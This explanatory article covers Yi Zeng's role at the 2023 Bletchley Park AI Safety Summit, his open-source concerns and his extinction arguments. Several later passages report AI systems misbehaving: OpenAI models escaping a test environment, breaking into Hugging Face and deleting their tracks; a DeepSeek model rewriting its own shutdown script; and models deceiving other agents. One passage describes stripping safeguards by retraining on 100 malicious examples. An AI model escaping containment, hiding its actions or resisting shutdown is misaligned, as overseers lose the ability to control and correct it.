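# Yi Zeng at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

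## Who Yi Zeng is and how the summit worked

Yi Zeng (曾毅) is a Chinese researcher who works on brain-inspired AI and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. On 1 November 2023, Zeng chaired a closed discussion at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day international meeting that the British government held at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking estate near London. Eight people chaired discussions that day, and Zeng was the only one from a Chinese institution. China's presence at the summit was disputed.

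### Zeng's posts in China

At the time, Zeng was a professor at the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. Zeng directed the institute's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and had founded the separate Center for Long-term AI. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, lists both titles.

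Zeng also had a long record in AI policy. In May 2019 Zeng led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a set of proposals for the research, governance and long-term planning of AI. TU Wien DIGHUM's undated profile, *Yi Zeng*, lists Zeng as a board member of the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the ministry that also supplied the head of China's delegation at Bletchley Park. It also lists Zeng as director of the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance at the Institute of Automation. Responsible AI UK's more recent *Professor Yi Zeng* lists the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance instead, probably the same body under a new name. Zeng also sat on expert groups for UNESCO and the World Health Organization, briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, and joined the UN High-level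 Advisory Body on AI days before the summit.

Zeng's main affiliation has since changed. Zeng lectured at Peking University's Yenching Academy on 5 November 2025, and that academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025) still lists Zeng at the Institute of Automation, with a newer post as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). By 4 July 2026, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gave Zeng's posts as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of AI and dean of Beijing-AISI. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026), from China News Service, repeated the Renmin title later that month. The move probably happened between November 2025 and July 2026, though neither outlet dated it. Neither mentioned the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but a short press description is weak evidence that Zeng had left it.

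### The format of the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the summit to reach agreement on the dangers of frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week beforehand, Sunak (2023) argued that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to address them together without one. He counted losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and added that some experts thought it would never happen.

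The summit was small. UKTN (2023), a British technology news outlet, reported around 100 guests, while the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150 representatives over two days. The higher figure may include people who came for only one day.

According to the UK government's published programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day began with a plenary, followed by two rounds of four parallel roundtables. The first round covered kinds of risk, and the second covered what developers, governments and scientists should do about them.

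| Roundtable | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
| 2 | Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 3 | Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister |
| 4 | Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| 5 | How developers should scale capability responsibly | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary |
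| 6 | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| 7 | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
| 8 | What the scientific community should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser |

The roundtables were closed, so the public record of them is second-hand. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* describes a livestream at the end of the day in which the chairs reported on their sessions. The British government also published a chair's summary of each roundtable, a page of bullet points. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) explains that the government discussed the points with the chairs and published them as host of the summit, not as British policy. The summaries don't name speakers, so any point in the summary of Zeng's roundtable may have come from anyone in the room. Only the livestream gives Zeng's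 own words.

In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the policy researcher Trisha Ray (2023) criticised the guest list. They credited the organisers with inviting governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but found that European and American research institutions filled much of the rest of the list. They blamed an opaque process in which some participants outside government learned they had a place a month or less before the summit. They also thought the agenda focused too much on catastrophic risk and too little on present harms such as election disinformation.

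### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, the day's main result. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

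The Declaration's commitments are loose. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international forums and future summits. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", which might differ with national circumstances and law. They wrote that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. No government took on a legal duty to test a model, restrict a company or found an institute. UKTN judged the Declaration more a symbolic first step than a roadmap. Binding regulation was never among the summit's goals, as Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

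In a clause that bears directly on Zeng's later proposal, the signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The clause leaves open who would run and fund the network and whether national testing bodies would belong to it.

### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak invited China against the wishes of some in the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask that the invitation be reconsidered and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* reports that other lawmakers questioned whether Beijing, which the West sees as a technological rival and a military threat, belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

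Outside Parliament, sceptics mostly questioned whether China would keep its promises. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military think tank, said that American diplomats had repeatedly tried to separate shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, from the wider rivalry, but that in their view China kept subordinating those problems to the rivalry. Drexel also pointed to the US government, which had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only weeks earlier. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, said that China was using advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, which was somewhat at odds with the values in the international agreements it signs.

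Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies Chinese technology, called China's invitation important because China and the United States are the two major players in developing frontier models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that rivals can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 despite being on bad terms. Sunak argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

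At the close of the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some had argued Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China's agreement to the Declaration refutes the second group. It is a much weaker answer to the first, because signing a non-binding text is weak evidence of how a government will behave when sensitive technology is at stake. Britain itself partly accepted Truss's point. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on the first day that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions, and that it might not be appropriate for China to join those.

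### Who came from China

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government and spoke at the opening plenary. Wu called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice in governing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Wu drew on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier and which favours discussions within the United Nations on an international institution for AI. Wu also defended the open release of models and every nation's right to develop AI. Drexel took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to the American chip controls.

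Besides the government, four Chinese organisations attended: the Academy, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and sent its chief executive, Brian Tse. The UK government's official list of participants, a separate page also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), put the Academy under "Academia and civil society", next to Concordia AI and Western universities. Zeng therefore attended formally as an academic, not as a spokesperson for Beijing, but he was hardly an outsider to the Chinese state. Reuters had reported before the summit that representatives of the Academy, the foreign ministry and the companies would join Wu, and Zeng held a seat on a committee of Wu's ministry.

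Accounts of the second day conflict. Kinnard reported that China did not attend, and Reuters at first reported much the same. Hall and Ray, in an article republished by the University of Southampton, wrote that Wu attended closed-door meetings of government leaders that day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The later evidence favours Hall and Ray. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry stated that Wu had been there on the Thursday, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) also reported that Wu's delegation attended on both days. A British spokesperson did not deny this but declined to discuss individual countries. Wu had missed the official handshakes and the group photograph, which probably explains the first reports.

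It is less clear which meeting Wu attended. While Sunak met a small group of governments and companies, Donelan was due to reconvene ministers in parallel, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises several ministerial roundtables from that day. Reuters wrote of a ministerial meeting, while Hall and Ray wrote of leaders' meetings. Most of the evidence would fit Wu having attended one of the ministerial sessions. Either way, China had no part in the day's most practical result, an agreement to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, none of them Chinese.

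### The scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park

Some of the scientists involved had already met in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Zeng was one of nineteen people who signed the resulting statement, which CHAI released on 31 October, the day before the summit.

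The signatories asked for much more than governments would accept a day later. They wanted states to require registration of every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to have independent auditors examine frontier developers. They called for "clear red lines" that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, and wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", similar to what Zeng would propose at Bletchley Park.

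The English version of the Ditchley statement reads "we believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The Bletchley Declaration uses neither "existential" nor "extinction". The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement is firmer than the English, with 将 ("will") in place of "may". CHAI published both versions above a single list of signatories, so the difference doesn't show which wording Zeng preferred.

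Just before the summit, the press reported that Chinese attendees had signed a warning about an "existential risk to humanity". This was the Ditchley statement, as the matching phrase and proposals for registration, audits and shutdown procedures show. The reports overstated one demand, describing the statement's "international coordination process" as an international regulatory body. The statement is easy to confuse with *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article from the same weeks by 24 experts, which also calls for a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethics and warns of possible human extinction. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang put their names to both, but Zeng is not among the four Chinese co-authors Concordia AI lists for the article.

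## What Zeng said at Bletchley Park

The record of Zeng's part in the summit consists only of the published summary of the roundtable, titled "Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability", and two passages from the livestream quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

A video of the opening plenary is online, but no recording or transcript of the chairs' livestream appears to be public. There also seems to be no interview with Zeng from the site, in English or Chinese. The Ben's Bites newsletter *Day 1 of UK's AI safety summit* has notes on the livestream, but they merge the chairs' remarks and leave out their names. One note, that open source "increases the surface area for unpredictable failures", sounds like Zeng. Another mentions a network of each country's safety institutes. The notes support ITPro's account but add nothing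 that is certainly Zeng's.

### The seven points of the roundtable summary

According to the summary, AI systems in late 2023 could do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier. The participants thought it "very likely" that, as investment grew, future systems would keep surprising people, sometimes in ways their creators had neither predicted nor intended. Models would also gain abilities by connecting to other systems, and there were too many possible combinations for anyone to foresee the results before release. For example, a developer can test a chatbot alone, but users may later link it to a company's database or to another model.

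The participants expected large benefits in health, education, science and the environment, but said that the properties that produce the benefits also produce the risks. They concluded that developers must build and test new models rigorously, "in secure conditions", and that promised benefits did not justify skipping or rushing the tests.

The sixth point is about open access models, the summit's term for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The participants granted that these models help research and transparency, but they were particularly concerned about misuse. Nobody can withdraw such a model after release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The participants asked for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. They welcomed the sharing of evaluation tools but warned that sharing them would not remove the risks, so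 people would have to keep watching for new ones.

If nobody can foresee what a model will do once it is connected to other systems, tests before release will also miss some of the dangers. The participants partly allowed for this by asking for continued monitoring, but monitoring helps only if someone can act on the findings. A company can restrict, retrain or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for caution about open access models even where nobody intends harm, though the summary mentions only misuse.

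The summary does not define secure conditions, set a capability level above which developers should keep weights private, or specify who would decide. Forecasting methods were on the roundtable's agenda but do not appear among the seven points. Open source was also on the agenda, so its inclusion in the summary is not evidence that Zeng raised it.

Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a calmer account in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. He judged the delegates "relatively sanguine" about managing unpredictable advances through testing and more public oversight. He also thought their scepticism about open models was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2, which Meta had released that summer. The summary of Zeng's roundtable names no company or model, so it doesn't support the remark about Meta. "Sanguine" also seems too calm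 a word for participants who expected to keep being surprised.

A later incident has strengthened the case for secure testing. 招, 刘 and 孔 reported that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had gone out of control during an internal evaluation. The models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

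At a Beijing forum that month, Zeng returned to unpredictability. Zeng's team had catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. Zeng took this to mean that many potential risks had not yet surfaced, but the count is weak evidence for that, because models may never display the remaining behaviours.

### The call for a safety network

In the livestream, Zeng began with the morning's news that the United States, like Britain, would have an AI safety institute, a national body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. He thought every country should have something similar, "but that's not enough". He said the institutes also needed to form "an AI safety network" and work together, in "the hope that maybe we can solve some of the unpredicted advances" and failures.

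The last phrase connects the proposal to the roundtable's subject. If failures are hard to predict, an institute in one country may learn of a danger that institutes elsewhere have missed. Zeng worded the proposal modestly, with a "maybe" and a "some", and did not say in the quoted remarks who would run the network or what its members would share.

ITPro took the remarks as a bad sign for the Bletchley Declaration, because Zeng was still lobbying for cooperation after governments had agreed to it. This is a harsh reading, since his request for a next step does not show that the agreement was empty. The signatories had backed a network for scientific research, and Zeng was asking for a more specific network of national institutes. ITPro made a stronger point when it noted that the summit ended without a fixed plan for sharing safety research.

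The seven points include neither the network nor human extinction. Zeng had just signed the Ditchley statement on existential risk, but the organisers had assigned loss of control to a separate roundtable, where participants discussed existential risk. This may explain why extinction is missing from the seven points. The quoted livestream remarks do not mention extinction either.

It is less clear why the network is missing from the government's summary. Participants in the roundtable on national policy discussed safety institutes, but thought that what the institutes would do still needed to be worked out. Zeng's roundtable may have discussed a network that the government then left out, or Zeng may have added the idea afterwards. Zeng said "we think that we should all have" an institute, and "we" could mean the roundtable, Zeng's colleagues or nobody in particular. It is safest to treat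 the seven points as the group's and the network as Zeng's own proposal.

### The disagreement with Wu Zhaohui over open source

The Chinese attendees differed most clearly over open source. Zeng said on the livestream that computer scientists of Zeng's generation had benefited greatly from Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. With large AI models, Zeng said, "we have to think about whether the paradigm for open source can continue". Zeng said the models carried great uncertainty and would be open to everyone, and asked how anyone could prevent people from misusing them.

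That morning, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who led China's delegation, had called for global collaboration to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The exact wording is not reliable, because NDTV was quoting an official translation and the South China Morning Post printed a slightly different version. "AI technologies" might mean the most capable models or only smaller tools. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the state news agency's report on the delegation's position, does not mention open source.

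The best argument for Wu's side is that open models widen access to AI. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model. If developers keep their weights private, everyone else depends on a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. With an open model, a university or company in a poorer country can adapt the system to its own language and run it without permission. One of the chairs seems to have made a similar point, since Ben's Bites noted that open source is "the antidote, if we want inclusive AI". Bill Drexel, the think-tank analyst who doubted that China would cooperate, told Henshall that China itself benefits from open release and that some in the West were starting to move away from it.

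There is also a safety argument for openness. In *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that outside researchers and companies can find flaws in an open model and build protections without waiting for one supplier. Its main example was the attack on Hugging Face, whose security team first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models but kept running into obstacles. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours. The case shows that open models can be valuable to defenders, but it is not evidence that they are less valuable to attackers.

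Zeng's side of the argument depends on a difference between AI models and Linux. A flaw in an operating system usually harms the people who run it, so they install the fix. A dangerous capability in a model may harm other people instead. Someone who downloads the model to plan a cyberattack has no reason to install a safer version, and the developer can't force them to.

Removing a model's safeguards also took little data and computing time. Concordia AI described an experiment from just before the summit in which researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara retrained open models on 100 malicious examples, using one hour on a graphics processor. The models then produced harmful content but remained largely useful for ordinary tasks. The method worked on five groups of models, including the Chinese InternLM and Baichuan2.

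How much this mattered in 2023 depended on how much harm the models could do. Participants in the roundtable on misuse thought that the best systems made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people. Open release of a weak model is also irreversible, but the model can do little harm. Zeng's question becomes harder as models improve, and Wu's policy is easiest to defend if somebody first checks each new model for dangerous capabilities. To that extent the two positions are compatible, since Wu had also called for human control of AI and Zeng had not proposed a ban.

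### Open models in China since the summit

China has since followed Wu's line in practice. CCTV's *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping encouraged open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Ten days after the conference opened, Moonshot AI announced the full open release of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest open model. DeepSeek and Alibaba released leading models within weeks. By spring 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the largest open-model platform.

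Because the Chinese government could have stopped the open releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but it covers only those models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the rise of China's open models and warned that this support might not last. By July 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best of these models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). The founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness and not from barriers. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change.

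Chinese institutions have since come to share some of the concern Zeng voiced. In September 2025, a standards body associated with the country's internet regulator warned that open release of foundation models would widen the impact of their flaws and "complicate repairs". It added that criminals would find it easier to train malicious versions, tech360.tv reported. 玉渊谭天 defended open models but wrote that China did not favour the unconditional spread of every capability. It passed on a proposal from people in the industry to keep basic capabilities open, limit some advanced ones, and put access controls and safety tests on the most dangerous.

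DeepSeek, a leading developer, has adopted a similar rule. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy that requires separate approvals to run a model on the company's servers and to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The distinction matters because people who download the weights run the model without the provider's filters unless they add their own. In a Concordia AI test about a week before the policy was published, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off.

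Zeng does not appear to have said in public whether these releases were wise. Zeng had an obvious chance to do so in November 2026, when speaking as head of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, whose theme included open source. In an interview there (邢, 2026, *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*), Zeng argued that safety and development should advance together and that research had shown a model could become highly safe with no real loss of ability. Zeng also wanted countries to warn one another of serious safety incidents.

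Neither idea answers the question from Bletchley Park. If safety requires so little sacrifice, developers have less excuse for releasing an unsafe model, but someone who downloads a safe one can still remove the safeguards. An international warning would reach honest users of an open model, but it would not remove copies from anyone else.

### Whether Zeng spoke for the Chinese government

Zeng formally attended as an academic, and Xinhua described the delegation's work without mentioning Zeng. But given Zeng's ties to the state, Zeng's position was closer to that of a government scientist than an independent critic.

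Three weeks after the summit, Zeng praised Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Zeng called the initiative "a positive response to global challenges" and said that it supported the UN's role in governing AI. In the published comments, Zeng warned of the misuse of AI but did not mention open source. The article shows that Zeng was willing to promote official policy, but it is weak evidence of Zeng's views because Chinese academics have good reasons to praise government policy in the state press whatever they think in private.

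The call for a network also fitted the official position, since Wu wanted "an international mechanism with broad participation". Only Zeng's remarks on open source differed from that position. They make it unlikely that Zeng was simply repeating the delegation's message, because someone sent to promote Wu's speech would hardly have questioned part of it to the foreign press on the same day.

The remarks are poor evidence of dissent, however. ITPro presented them as Zeng's summary of the group's concerns, which the organisers had asked the chairs to give. Officials may also have known what Zeng would say and approved of it. Drexel suspected this of the Chinese academics who had signed *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that autumn, and told Henshall that joining the safety discussion might at least give Beijing time for its own AI development. This was speculation about an article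 that Zeng had not signed, but no public evidence rules out prior approval in Zeng's case.

Zeng does not seem to have lost any official standing over the remarks. In April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Yi Zeng* (2025) still listed Zeng on China's national AI governance committee. That would be unsurprising if Chinese officials were undecided about open models in 2023. The standards body's warning two years later suggests that some of them shared Zeng's doubts.

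## Zeng's argument that AI could cause human extinction

Zeng made this argument most fully on 18 July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley Park summit, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. Britain was presiding and invited two outside speakers: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng, who offered "my personal view". There are two versions of Zeng's speech. *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023) is the verbatim record, and *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023) is the text he published, which Global Times printed the next day.

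### The Security Council briefing

Zeng spent most of the speech on subjects other than extinction. Zeng began with good uses of AI and complained that people applying it to the UN's development goals had concentrated on education and health and neglected biodiversity, climate and peace. Zeng wanted governments to use AI to spot disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them.

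Zeng then set out a premise on which much of the speech depends. Current AI systems, including chatbots, process information without really understanding it, so they are "not truly intelligent" and nobody should trust them as responsible agents. Zeng drew several conclusions:

- AI should not make life-and-death decisions, and people must control every AI-enabled weapon. The control has to be real, so designers must not overload operators with more information than they can handle. States must also stop such weapons from spreading.
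- Humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.
- Governments should not automate diplomacy, least of all negotiations with other countries.
- AI should never pretend to be human. Zeng called it misleading and even irresponsible for chatbots to write "I think" or "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model.

Zeng briefly argued to the Council that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction." In the near term, Zeng said, people have found no way to protect themselves if AI exploits human weaknesses, and an AI that did so would not know what humans, life and death are. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence, a possible future AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, a practical reason to protect humankind. Zeng thought a solution might take decades to find.

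Zeng made a comparatively modest request of the Council, asking its members to consider a working group on AI for peace and security that would study near-term and long-term problems. Zeng expected experts to work more flexibly, agree more easily on scientific points, and then help the members decide. Zeng thought the UN as a whole should have the central role in a wider framework.

Others at the summit also mentioned existential risk, but more cautiously. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attributed the warning to the creators of generative AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Zeng considered the lack of any protection reason enough to worry already.

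### From manipulation to extinction

Zeng's argument establishes that the risk is above zero if a danger exists and nobody has a defence against it. It does not show how large the risk is, and Zeng offered no probability.

Zeng did not estimate the probability of extinction, but others have. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), in *AI可能毁灭人类？专家接连警告*, listed estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10–25%, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and the physicist Max Tegmark at over 90%. These figures are personal judgements that share no common method, so an estimate from Zeng would have settled little. But a government that must divide its attention between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs at least a rough ranking of these risks, and the briefing does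 not give one.

The near-term half of Zeng's argument also does not explain how manipulation would lead to extinction. Fraudsters and propagandists exploit human weaknesses all the time without endangering the species.

The passage on diplomacy comes closest to explaining how AI could cause extinction. According to the UN record, Zeng warned that AI in negotiations could exploit and amplify "deception and distrust" and so create catastrophic risks. The published text omits the remark about distrust. Zeng did not describe a war starting this way, though one can imagine two nuclear powers relying on AI advice during a crisis, coming to distrust each other more, and going to war. Even then, extinction would require that nobody survives, or that too few do to recover, which is much harder to bring about than a war.

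Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who convened the Ditchley Park meeting, gave a more complete account at UN headquarters in September 2026. He said that serious risks arise when an AI system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Such a system need not defeat technical security, he said, because it could persuade a person to act for it. Zeng's near-term argument, that people are a weak point in any defence because they are easy to manipulate, covers only one of Bengio's three conditions, the environment. Zeng did not show that near-term systems would have a dangerous goal or the ability to carry it out.

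Somebody might instead use AI deliberately to cause a catastrophe. Zeng warned that people were very likely to misuse AI-enabled weapons. But a human would then be supplying the goal, so it wouldn't matter whether the AI understands death.

### Whether a system without understanding could end humanity

Zeng told the Council that AI was not truly intelligent but could still wipe out the human race. These claims are compatible, since a virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything. Zeng sees the lack of understanding as part of the danger, because a system that does not know what death is has no reason of its own to avoid causing it.

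The premise creates a difficulty, because manipulating people seems to require some grasp of what they believe and want, which is close to what Zeng said AI lacked. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, the Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (方舟子, 2026) starts from the same premise as Zeng but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that because today's AI has no real intelligence, the idea of a superintelligence that exterminates humanity is science fiction. But he also thinks that AI out of human control could cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely as models learn to program themselves.

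Zeng's later work resolves this problem by separating understanding from performance. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still hold that current AI has neither real understanding nor real thought, but they also cite research in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents and carried out deceptive strategies. If a model can reliably deceive people, its lack of understanding does not make them safer.

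By late 2026, the premise that AI is not truly intelligent was even less reassuring. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also deleted their tracks, according to Fang, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Whether such software "really" understands what it is doing has become a philosophical question, and the answer has very little bearing on how much damage the software could do. The premise is therefore still a reason not to trust AI with decisions, but no longer a reason to think AI is weak.

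### Why a superintelligence might not protect people

The long-term argument needs fewer steps, because a superintelligence would by definition have the capability that near-term systems may lack. But even if it had no reason to protect humans, extinction would follow only if it wanted something that conflicted with human survival, or if it damaged the conditions for human life as a side effect and did not care.

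Zeng and colleagues use an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that indifference can be dangerous. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, although few humans wish them ill. Zeng and colleagues see hope in one difference, which is that people can still shape the machines that may one day surpass them, whereas gorillas had no way to shape human behaviour.

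This also explains a puzzling remark in the Security Council speech, that humans may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. Zeng and colleagues argue that a superintelligence will learn from the example people set, so if humans treat weaker species badly, it may treat humans badly too. This is speculation, and they offer no experiment to support it. An AI system's behavior may depend far more on how its developers train it than on what it concludes from how humans have treated animals.

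### Two other roundtables at Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park, the participants in Roundtable 3, on loss of control, were less alarmed than Zeng had been in July. According to the UK government's summary, they thought the models of 2023 posed no existential risk. They considered those models relatively easy to control because the models needed human prompting, usually failed when they had to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world.

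They were much less sure about future systems. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. They thought it might be appropriate to restrict some aspects of frontier development more tightly, or even pause them. They also agreed with Zeng that people should not hand certain decisions to AI.

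Whether this contradicts Zeng depends on what "near-term" means. If Zeng meant AI of the next several years, the two positions are close. But Zeng's reason, that people have no protection against manipulation, applied equally to the chatbots of July 2023, and for those the roundtable's judgement was better supported. The roundtable's reasons look weaker now, because the OpenAI incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can do little in the real world. Even so, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low, while putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, Cailian Press reported. Hubinger feared that AI would improve itself until it became a superintelligence.

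Participants in Roundtable 4, on the integration of AI into society, concluded that known frontier AI was "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Here "existential" describes a threat to institutions rather than to human survival, and the threat came from systems already in use. The participants wanted governments to start with existing tools, such as privacy and liability rules, and to test how models behave in real social settings. An AI that manipulates people by exploiting human weaknesses could sway an election long before it could endanger humanity, so Zeng's near-term premise about such manipulation arguably supports the roundtable's concern better than it supports Zeng's own conclusion.

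### The case against the extinction framing

Critics of the extinction framing argue that attention is limited, and that a danger nobody can measure may crowd out harms that people can already document and reduce. This is a better argument than claiming that extinction will never happen. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made this kind of complaint in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, two months before the summit, and Hall and Ray made a similar one about the summit's agenda.

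The critics also ask who gains from warnings about AI. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, pointed out that Sam Altman, who has warned about AI for a decade, has a lot to gain from talking up what OpenAI's technology can do. The head of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July 2026 attack, still thinks people exaggerate the danger. Fang quotes the executive comparing AI developers who warn about AI to an air-conditioner salesman who talks about global warming.

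This second objection has less force against Zeng, who does not sell models. Zeng does run an AI safety institute, which benefits when officials worry about AI's dangers, but specialists in almost any hazard benefit when officials worry about that hazard.

The first objection is harder to answer, because almost none of Zeng's practical conclusions depend on the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, keeping AI out of negotiations and stopping chatbots from posing as people would all make sense even if the worst possible outcome were a war or a wave of fraud. The extinction claim matters mainly for the long-term problem, where the possible loss is so large that even a small probability would justify years of research in advance.

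### How the argument changed between 2023 and 2026

Before the Security Council met, two open letters had made extinction from AI a topic of public discussion. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng appears to have signed both, and certainly signed the Ditchley statement that October.

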